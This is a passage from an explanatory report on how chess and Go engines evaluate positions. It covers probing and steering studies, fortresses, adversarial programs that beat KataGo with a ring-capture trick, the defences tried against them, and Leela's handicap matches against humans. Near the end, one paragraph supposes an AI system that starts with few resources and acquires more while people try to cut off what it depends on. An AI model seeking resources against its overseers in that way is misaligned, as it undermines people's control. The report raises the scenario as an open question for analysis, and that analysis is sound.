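The network still looked ahead on forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, they found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In 97 percent of cases, Leela's value estimate was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

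The switch away from the correct move usually happens very late. In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, so the change happened in the final layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

To find out which kinds of moves the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used scores for king safety and threats that programmers had hand-written for an old version of Stockfish. They calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change these scores. The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

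The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal state. At layer 13, they added a pattern that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

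This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the 71.7 percent figure probably overstates its share. The same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore discarded answers. Steering towards aggression should help with most sets of puzzles, because so many solutions are sacrifices. These results do not show whether the steered network would play better over whole games, where many tempting sacrifices are unsound.

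Leela's policy network is trained to predict which moves a search will examine most often. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93 percent of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have discouraged the network's mistakes. Such positions probably never came up in training. The most likely explanation is that caution works well in most of the positions that did come up, and the network also applies it to rare positions where it is wrong. With enough search, the full engine finds the solutions again.

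Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29 percent and gave another move, a pawn capture, 36 percent. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 92 percent. They trace the original low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence.

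The preference for safe moves is the closest thing in this research to a positional habit that works separately from calculation. It also makes a network's reasoning harder to infer from its moves, because a quiet move may look like an effort to build a long-term advantage when the network has represented a forced win and discarded it.

### How networks represent positional advantages

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes on different layers of AlphaZero's network, at many stages of its training, to see whether they could recover human chess concepts. They could recover many of them, although AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself. Material explained much of the network's value estimates early in training, and subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety became important later.

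The probes show that AlphaZero's internal numbers vary with these concepts, but the network might be using something else that usually accompanies them. Schut and colleagues, who taught ideas from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that separated lines its search preferred from lines it rejected, rather than starting from human concepts. They kept the patterns that a weaker network could learn from examples. Because they found these ideas by comparing sequences of moves, the ideas may include information about how the game is likely to continue as well as judgements of the present position.

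In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human reviewers' comments on about 9,500 Go games. They trained probes to predict from a network's internal numbers whether the comment on a position mentioned a particular Go term. They tested a network that had learned to play at a good amateur level by imitating moves from existing games, and a much stronger one trained through self-play.

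| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Wall | Line of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.74 means that, given one position whose comment mentions a wall and one whose comment does not, the probe ranks the first higher 74 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores are low partly because reviewers often leave out what both players can already see. The two networks scored almost the same, so having these concepts does not explain why one plays so much better. The study is also purely correlational, and Tomlin and colleagues did not try to write a rule to check whether vague ideas such as influence were present on the board.

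A commenter on a 2023 forum post about Go networks describes more direct evidence of a positional concept. A small network was trained only to predict the next move in human games, yet one of its layers contained what looked like a map of the territory each player would end up with.

Du's post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines the ladder, a long forcing sequence in which the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture on every move. The chase normally succeeds when it reaches the edge, but a single defending stone in its path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. A person usually reads a ladder by following the diagonal until it meets a stone or the edge.

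Du tested Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, without search on 50 pairs of boards. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of about 40 percent when the path was clear and 3 percent when there was a breaker. The network has 256 channels, each a set of numbers covering the whole board. Replacing one of them in only the first five of the 40 layers produced 80 percent of the difference in probability.

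Information in Leela Zero can spread only two points across the board per layer, so the network evaluates the ladder almost as soon as information about the breaker can reach the attacking stones. Du could not establish how it does this. It may follow the chase in some compressed form, or it may have learned a geometric shortcut that checks the diagonal for stones. A shortcut would give the result of a long sequence without representing its moves, as the counting rule does in Nim.

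### Quiet positions

The chess studies that found look-ahead used positions chosen because they were likely to require it. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 tactical puzzles and removed any in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent. They also removed puzzles that Leela failed and those in which the opponent's reply was not clear, which left about 22,500. They say they are not claiming that Leela looks ahead in every position, and point out that human players also judge many positions without calculating.

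This selection leaves out most of the positions that call for moves such as placing a knight on an outpost or building a wall in Go. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a chess network looks ahead in quiet positions, or whether a Go network does so when it builds influence. Du's ladders are as forcing as the chess puzzles, and Lin and colleagues did not test for look-ahead in their random positions.

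The existing methods would be hard to apply to quiet positions. A puzzle has one correct continuation, so researchers know which future move to look for and which square to patch. In a quiet position, several moves may be almost equally good, and the opponent may have ten reasonable replies. Researchers could instead train a probe to predict where a knight will stand ten moves later, but it might succeed only because knights near an outpost usually end up on it. They would have to show that the network uses a representation of the later moves, and not just the features of the present position that make those moves likely.

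## Positions and opponents that defeat the evaluation

Even the strongest engines badly misjudge a few kinds of position. In chess, an engine may build an enormous advantage that it can never turn into a win. In Go, researchers have trained a program that beats a superhuman engine in almost every game by steering it into positions it misjudges.

### A winning score in a drawn position

A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold forever despite being far behind in material. One extreme example is named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of 29 points on the usual scale. But Black's king, queen and rooks are jammed together at the edge of the board among pawns that cannot advance, with no legal moves. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares, so White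 can keep moving the king between light squares, where no bishop can attack it. White only has to avoid capturing a rook, which would open a way out for the pieces behind it.

An engine that relies on material scores this position as winning for Black. Searching deeper doesn't help much, because every line leads to another position with the same material and about the same score. The score drops to 0 only when the search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which may be a hundred half-moves away. In many fortresses, the stronger side can postpone the draw by moving a pawn or giving up a piece, which restarts the count. This resembles the horizon effect, except that there is no hidden loss beyond the horizon.

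*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a simpler case. White has extra material, including rooks that can move freely, but Black never has to capture the rooks and can keep moving the king back and forth. Stockfish scores the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move draw.

By the time an engine reaches a fortress, it has usually already made its mistake. Suppose it can choose between a winning ending in which it is a pawn ahead and a drawn fortress in which it is a rook ahead. It scores the fortress higher and chooses it. Every move in the fortress keeps the draw, so the engine makes no further error, and its score doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

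### Why the fault survives

A commenter on the Stockfish essay explains why the developers have not prioritized fortresses. Every change to Stockfish must pass a long series of games against the old version. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses correctly but played slightly worse overall.

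A rough calculation supports this. Suppose better handling of fortresses would gain half a point in one game out of a thousand, an average of 0.0005 points per game, or about a third of an Elo point. If half of all games are draws, it would take about two million games to distinguish that gain from luck with reasonable confidence. If the extra code also slowed the search a little, the loss elsewhere could easily exceed the gain.

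The essay's author replied that the problem is more fundamental, because the engine's evaluation adds up separate features while people see the position as a whole. The two explanations are compatible, because testing by average results gives developers little reason to replace a method that works in nearly every game.

### Can a network recognize a fortress?

According to the essay, Leela does no better than Stockfish on positions like these. Monroe and Chalmers report an exception from an online engine tournament. Leela, using a 190-million-parameter transformer that they had trained, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew.

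They later gave a position from that game to their larger network, without search. Only moving the king to g7 held the draw, and the network gave that move a probability of 92.8 percent. It put the chance of a draw at 76.3 percent and of a loss at 21.5 percent. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored the position at +7. For more than a hundred moves, its score stayed above +3, which Monroe and Chalmers estimate corresponds to a winning probability of over 99 percent.

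A value network can score a position as a draw without searching fifty moves ahead if enough similar positions ended in draws during self-play. But this is only one example, chosen by the network's developers. It also came from a real game, and the positions in the essay may be much less like those in Leela's training.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested that explanation directly. They collected 53 fortresses and Penrose-style positions and gave them to a version of AlphaZero with a reduced training run. With a million rounds of search per position, it got only 3.64 percent right. In the original Penrose position, which is a draw, its network predicted a win for White, and after searching it predicted a loss.

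The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from these positions, without showing it the solutions. Its success rate rose to 96.23 percent, and then to 100 percent after they made its play more exploratory and varied the fifty-move count in the starting positions.

AlphaZero could learn to judge fortresses, but what it learned transferred only to similar ones. It got 88.24 percent right when the researchers trained it on a random part of the set and tested it on the rest, but 11.76 percent when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a different one. Chess players had composed or collected these positions to trick computers, so the low scores don't show how often an engine makes mistakes in ordinary games.

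Both engines have changed since these tests. *Zugwise* (2026), a paper on digitizing handwritten scoresheets, uses Stockfish 19, and the commenter on the essay mentions "some recent progress" on fortresses without giving details. The older results don't show how often current versions make the same mistake.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Fortresses show that an engine's score can be wrong, but an engine seldom meets one by chance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an opponent looks for such errors. They tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero did. Its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor.

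The attacking program began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play engine uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

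An attacker that loses every game to a superhuman engine has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. After that, they gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones cannot escape capture. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before capturing them. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after only 20 processor-days of training. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

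### The circular group

A second attacker found a flaw in how this patched version of KataGo evaluates the stones themselves. The attacker lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of its stones with a large connected ring. It then surrounds the ring and fills the last empty points next to it, capturing the whole ring at once.

For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. A human player would count the ring's remaining empty points and defend it in time.

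The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one round of Monte Carlo tree search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
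|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits per move. That is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096 visits, and it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Fifty games leave a wide margin of error, but the attacker's true success rate against that setting is very unlikely to be below half.

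A human can get the same result without a computer's precision. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it unaided. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should let a human professional beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

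The trained attacker itself did less well against other engines. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine, although it had never played either and predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. Human players have since used the ring to beat both engines and several others, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal numbers for a position containing a ring of stones and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The two sets of numbers were similar until layer 26, where a few groups of them diverged sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same groups. This narrows down where the error arises but does not explain why.

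### Defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' page of results. With 32 visits per move, it won all 50 games. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the new networks, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

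Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training and added two of their own. For the first, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go engine around a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. Most Go networks instead use convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on very large groups.

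Each defence worked well against the attack that already existed, and each failed against an attacker that could practise on the defended program.

| Defence | Success of an earlier attack | Success of a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions, December 2023 network | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
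| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024, but another attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The new engine, which uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, reached roughly the level of top professionals with enough search. It still evaluated rings incorrectly, even on an 11-by-11 board, so convolutions alone do not cause the problem.

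One of the new attacks worked without a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. The attacker's apparently dead stones then became alive. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, after training with 6 percent of KataGo's computing power.

Another attack, on the program from the nine-round arms race, exploited good positional habits by leading the program to build bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. Players normally value this shape as an efficient and strong connection, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page that presents these games. In one game, the joints had become part of a large ring by move 102. Each of these moves would probably look sensible in an ordinary game.

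This attack won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* guesses that the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. The sharp fall fits that idea, but some attacks still work at 65,536 visits, which suggests that delay cannot be the whole explanation.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 of the original attacker's games, the probability of falling for the attack was 70.44 percent for an ordinary network and 23.91 percent for the mixed one. However, the other defences also did well against existing attacks, and these figures don't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

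These 2024 results appear to be the latest published tests of defences for Go engines. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports consistent findings for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run per defence, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it shows that equally strong programs can differ in their resistance to attack.

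### Why self-play leaves such errors

In self-play, both players misjudge the same positions. If KataGo scores an endangered ring as safe, neither copy will try to capture it, and the games will rarely contain the result that would correct the score. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining explanation, though they have not tested it against other training methods. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Zahavy and colleagues tried something similar in chess by training a team of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. Choosing among these players made the team about 50 Elo points stronger than a single AlphaZero, but they did not test the team against an opponent trained to attack it.

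The attacks weaken one part of the argument from positional play. By its own score, KataGo accumulates advantage successfully, improving its position move after move until its lead seems decisive. But it loses the game because of the ring of stones that it counts as an asset. Its search doesn't provide a separate check on the score, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

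An evaluation with a low average error can still be exploited. Suppose its score is badly wrong in positions that arise in only one game out of 10,000. The error has almost no effect on results against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who can steer towards those positions may reach them in nearly every game. Leela did something similar on a small scale when it headed for a fortress that Stockfish could not recognize.

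### The flaw matters only to an opponent who can use it

These engines still beat nearly everyone. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, accepted a two-stone head start for a match against KataGo in July 2026, explaining that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). The Stockfish essay draws the same conclusion from fortresses, arguing that a program can misjudge positions that a beginner understands and still defeat every human player.

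The reply is correct about ordinary games, so an accumulator can dominate without a perfect score. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Finding the ring took thousands of processor-days and unlimited practice against a copy of the engine. The defences also made new attacks harder to find and often less reliable.

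Once someone had found the method, though, others could learn it from game records and use it against engines whose networks they had never seen. KataGo's fixed network also made this easier, because a trick that worked in one game would work again in the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the engine keep learning while an attacker probes it. The attacker would then have to find a new error before the engine corrected the last one.

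## Handicap matches: winning from far behind

When two chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can give odds by starting without one or more pieces. Odds games test how far skill can make up for missing resources. Engines have improved at them so much since 2023 that the early results are now mainly of historical interest.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played full-strength Stockfish 14 with several different handicaps. In an even game, the Elo formula would give such a player about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, the amateur won about half of the few games played.

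Rook odds were much harder, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops on the usual scale. The amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. The extra rook starts shut in the corner and is usually most useful late in the game, so in the opening the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material. The amateur lost every game at knight odds.

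The amateur won by avoiding large mistakes and trading pieces. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The amateur concluded that a player with a large enough advantage in resources can defeat even a vastly more skilled opponent.

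Stockfish was a poor choice for testing that conclusion because its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it has little basis for preferring moves that give the opponent difficult problems. AlphaGo had the same weakness in the game it lost to Lee Sedol.

### Contempt

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting called contempt, which specifies how much stronger the engine is than its opponent. Leela then adjusts its forecast of a win, draw or loss to the difference in rating and to how accurately players at that level play. For knight odds, the developers suggested treating Leela as a 2700 player and the opponent as 250 points weaker. With this setting, two moves that both lose against perfect play can have very different scores.

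The developers put a knight-odds bot on Lichess that November, as Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced. Contempt had changed how Leela scored positions, but its policy network still suggested moves suited to ordinary chess. According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), the developers therefore trained special networks on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that these networks needed less search to find reasonable moves and played better with several pieces missing.

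### Search-contempt

Searching longer could make Leela worse at odds chess. Monte Carlo tree search picks the opponent's replies by the same rule as its own moves, and the longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the best reply, so the simulated opponent gets stronger along with the engine.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by fixing, early in the search, how often the imagined opponent chooses each reply. Suppose Leela can set a trap that wins if the opponent makes the natural reply and loses if the opponent finds the one refutation. After ten rounds of search, Leela has tried the natural reply six times and the refutation four times, so the trap scores 60 percent. Ordinary search then spends nearly all its remaining rounds on the refutation, because it is the better reply, and the score falls towards 0. Search-contempt keeps choosing between the two replies in the original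 ratio of six to four, so the score stays near 60 percent. Leela still improves its own moves as usual.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As ordinary search increased from 800 to 20,000 positions, it became better at chess but worse at winning without a queen. Skill at coming from behind is therefore partly separate from general playing strength. After the developers added search-contempt to the Lichess bots in February 2025, the bots gained about 150 rating points against people.

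The method can weaken the engine's position if the opponent doesn't make the expected mistake. In one balanced position from Joshi's experiments with ordinary chess, a quiet rook move would have kept the game level. Search-contempt advanced a pawn instead, because the resulting position looked slightly favourable at a shallow depth. It was in fact nearly lost, with a value of −0.82 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

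### Keeping the game complicated

Odds bots try to keep pieces on the board for the same reason the amateur tried to remove them. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who used to develop the engine Komodo, now runs the Leela odds bots. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post on Lichess matches, Kaufman (2025) explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He says this holds against engines too, and that in tests the bots played far better than ordinary engines when giving odds, at least against programs trained on human games.

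Leela does make exchanges when they leave the opponent's remaining pieces with less to do. In *GM David Navara*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) gives the example of a game in which Leela, a knight down against a player rated 2354, exchanged bishops and then advanced its pawns on the kingside. Black offered to return the extra piece for a pawn to free its position, but Leela declined. Ten moves later, a quiet king move trapped a black rook in the middle of the board, and Black soon resigned.

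Leela squeezed this opponent much as Karpov squeezed Unzicker, but it started from a lost position. Under the minimax rule, Leela's moves could not improve the exact value of the game. Only Black's mistakes could do that, and the squeeze made them more likely. Odds games are therefore weak evidence that a player can accumulate advantages against sound play, but much better evidence that a player can win without knowing in advance which mistake the opponent will make.

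Sometimes the opponent gives the engine nothing to exploit. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Lichess player rated 2082, posted several of his rook-odds games in the same forum thread. In two of them he locked the position with pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares. Leela rearranged its pieces behind the pawns for dozens of moves but could not break through, and one of these games lasted 125 moves. Restrepo drew 5 of his 14 games and lost the other 9, even with an extra rook.

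### Grandmasters at knight odds

In the time controls below, 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. Rapid games allow each player roughly 10 to 30 minutes, and classical games an hour or more.

| Grandmaster | Date | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | 15+10 | 15–3 |
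| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | 3+2 | 14–2 |

Navara faced Leela before it had a network trained for odds. He prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games and set five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. He won so easily at 5+3 that he shortened the time control to give Leela a better chance. Both of his losses came after that. In one, Sadler thought Navara's advantage had not shrunk, but Navara was running out of time to work out how to use it. He still won the last two games, which were played at the fastest time control.

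The specialized network was far more successful. Lenderman's 18 games were unofficial, but Marcogio9 notes that the best previous result at knight odds was Komodo's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses across three matches against grandmasters. Kaufman writes in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that Liang's match began at 10+5 and that he could ask for a different time control after every two games.

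Kaufman called the next match the ultimate test of knight odds against a grandmaster "with adequate time to think" in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024). Leela moved almost instantly, while Benjamin had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). VnExpress's newspaper report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes how Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion rated 2473, won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns. In the fifth game he overlooked a move and lost a piece. He then protected his lead with draws, even when he was well ahead on the board. At one point Leela could have forced a draw but chose a weaker move to keep winning chances.

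Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did much worse with less time. He won his first game against the knight-odds bot, then lost 13 and drew 2. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura had planned three games but kept playing in the hope of a second win. Kaufman thinks he resigned some games too early because he was no longer interested in fighting for a draw.

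Nakamura expected rook odds to be much easier. In a blitz match that ended on 30 June 2025, he also had the advantage of moving first in 8 of the 14 games. He still lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins and five draws. Against the queen-odds bot, he drew a match of bullet games, which are faster than blitz.

### Rook odds with time to think

The best test at classical speed took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players faced Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

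The rook-odds players were rated from 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166. Leela scored 71 percent, equivalent to a rating of 2321, though the margin of error over 31 games is about 13 percentage points either way. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. Leela also repeated moves fairly readily for an early draw when it stood badly, because its settings are meant for an opponent good enough to score 50 percent. Weaker players accepted these draws in games they might have won.

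Nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. A player who starts a rook ahead and wins has, almost by definition, kept those chances high throughout, so the 97 percent threshold is partly a result of how Lichess measures accuracy. Even so, a player with an extra rook and more than an hour and a half to think would normally expect to win with 90 percent accuracy.

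The five human winners simplified into endings that Leela could not hold. When Leela won, it usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until a serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, then won after the opponent made further small errors. Few of these were obvious blunders, and most came in complicated positions that a master could have solved with enough time.

### A queen for a knight

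In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games at odds of queen for knight. White starts without a queen and Black without one knight, a difference of 6 points. The bot had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds.

Leela scored more than 86 percent in the first 300 games, most of them at 3+0. Kaufman then allowed 3+1, and international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead, 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the next best, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32. Kaufman then opened a similar challenge at odds of two knights, and again expected only a player of about Xiong's strength to win.

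Leela often closed the position so that the opponent could make progress only by giving back material. Closed positions can help either side, and Benjamin had used them to beat Leela at knight odds. They remove tactical risks for a player who is ahead and has an hour to think, but the same player with three minutes does not have enough time to break them down.

The bots became much better at queen odds, in which they start without their queen. Early in 2024, the first queen-odds bot played at a rating of about 1800 on Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By the end of 2025, a person needed to be almost as strong as an international master to break even with the bot in blitz. The developers had changed only how the engine played, and the rules and handicap were the same.

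### What extra time is worth

People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela at queen-for-knight odds. Over 70 moves, an added second per move increases a player's thinking time from 180 seconds to 250, or by 39 percent. Leela's performance at 3+1 was more than 100 rating points lower than at the faster speeds, although some of that drop came from opponents having already practised.

Kaufman compared longer and shorter games at rook odds. In blitz against players from the world's top 50, Leela had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, a performance rating of 2909. In the longer games in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2321, which suggests that more time to think was worth about 600 points to the humans. But the two groups of players were very different, and within the Jerusalem group Leela performed better against stronger opponents. Its rating against the titled players was 2417,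 which would reduce the gap to about 490.

Kaufman also guessed that Nakamura would be about level with the knight-odds bot at 10+5. Another forum member pointed out that Nakamura's 12.5 percent score implied a gap of 338 points, which seemed too large to close with three times as many minutes. Kaufman agreed that the extra time might be worth about 200 points, and said the match would at least be close without the early resignations.

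In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves very little because people make simple oversights at that speed. He asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players would rarely play such long games for small prizes, and that cheating with an engine would be harder to detect. He expects the bots to perform several hundred points worse at long time controls. He thinks people lose partly because Leela outplays them and partly through tactical blunders, and that at full queen odds they usually make at least one fairly obvious blunder. Whittington asked to see the more impressive wins, but Kaufman had not collected them.

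Most of the figures on these bots come from Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, writes their opening books, tunes their settings and tests them, as *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes. The games are public on Lichess, so anyone can check the results, and Sadler and VnExpress independently reported two of the matches. Kaufman's estimates of the rating at which a human breaks even deserve more caution. For classical games, he puts that rating at about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds, but he bases this on only 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem and very few knight-odds games.

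### Skill against resources

The matches suggest that extra resources don't make up for skill at a fixed rate. At 90+30, a rook was not enough for a group of players averaging 2166, while a knight and an hour were enough for Benjamin. Extra material is also worth less to a player who can't use it well. Kaufman once estimated that he could give a knight to a student about 600 rating points below him and break even, but that a knight is only a slight edge between typical eight-year-olds.

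A weaker version of the amateur's conclusion about Stockfish may well be true: for each handicap, some level of human skill and thinking time is enough to win. But an engine trained for handicap play could do much better than the 2023 games suggested. A forecast based on the best engine available at queen odds in 2023 would have been wrong within two years.

Chess also limits how either side can change the balance of resources. Players can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, and they cannot bring in allies or change the rules. An AI system that started with few resources might acquire more, and people who noticed the danger might join forces against it or cut off what it depends on. Any of these could matter more than a handicap of a knight or a rook, and the matches do not show which side would benefit.

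The human players had to compete without an engine, and Kaufman withheld the prize from anyone suspected of using one. Engine help alone would overturn the results, since an amateur with Stockfish choosing the moves could keep the extra queen and win almost every game.

The humans could also lose and try again. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Another grandmaster, David Paravyan, played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one.

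## Tests in settings with hidden rules, many parties or no fixed end

A chess player knows the rules, sees the whole board, faces one opponent and plays until the game ends. Researchers have tested programs in settings that lack one or more of these conditions. Many recent tests use language-model agents, in which software repeatedly shows a language model the current situation and carries out the action it picks. These models usually write out some reasoning before they act. When that reasoning works through possible future actions, it is explicit planning, though less systematic than an engine's search.

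### Learning the rules by playing

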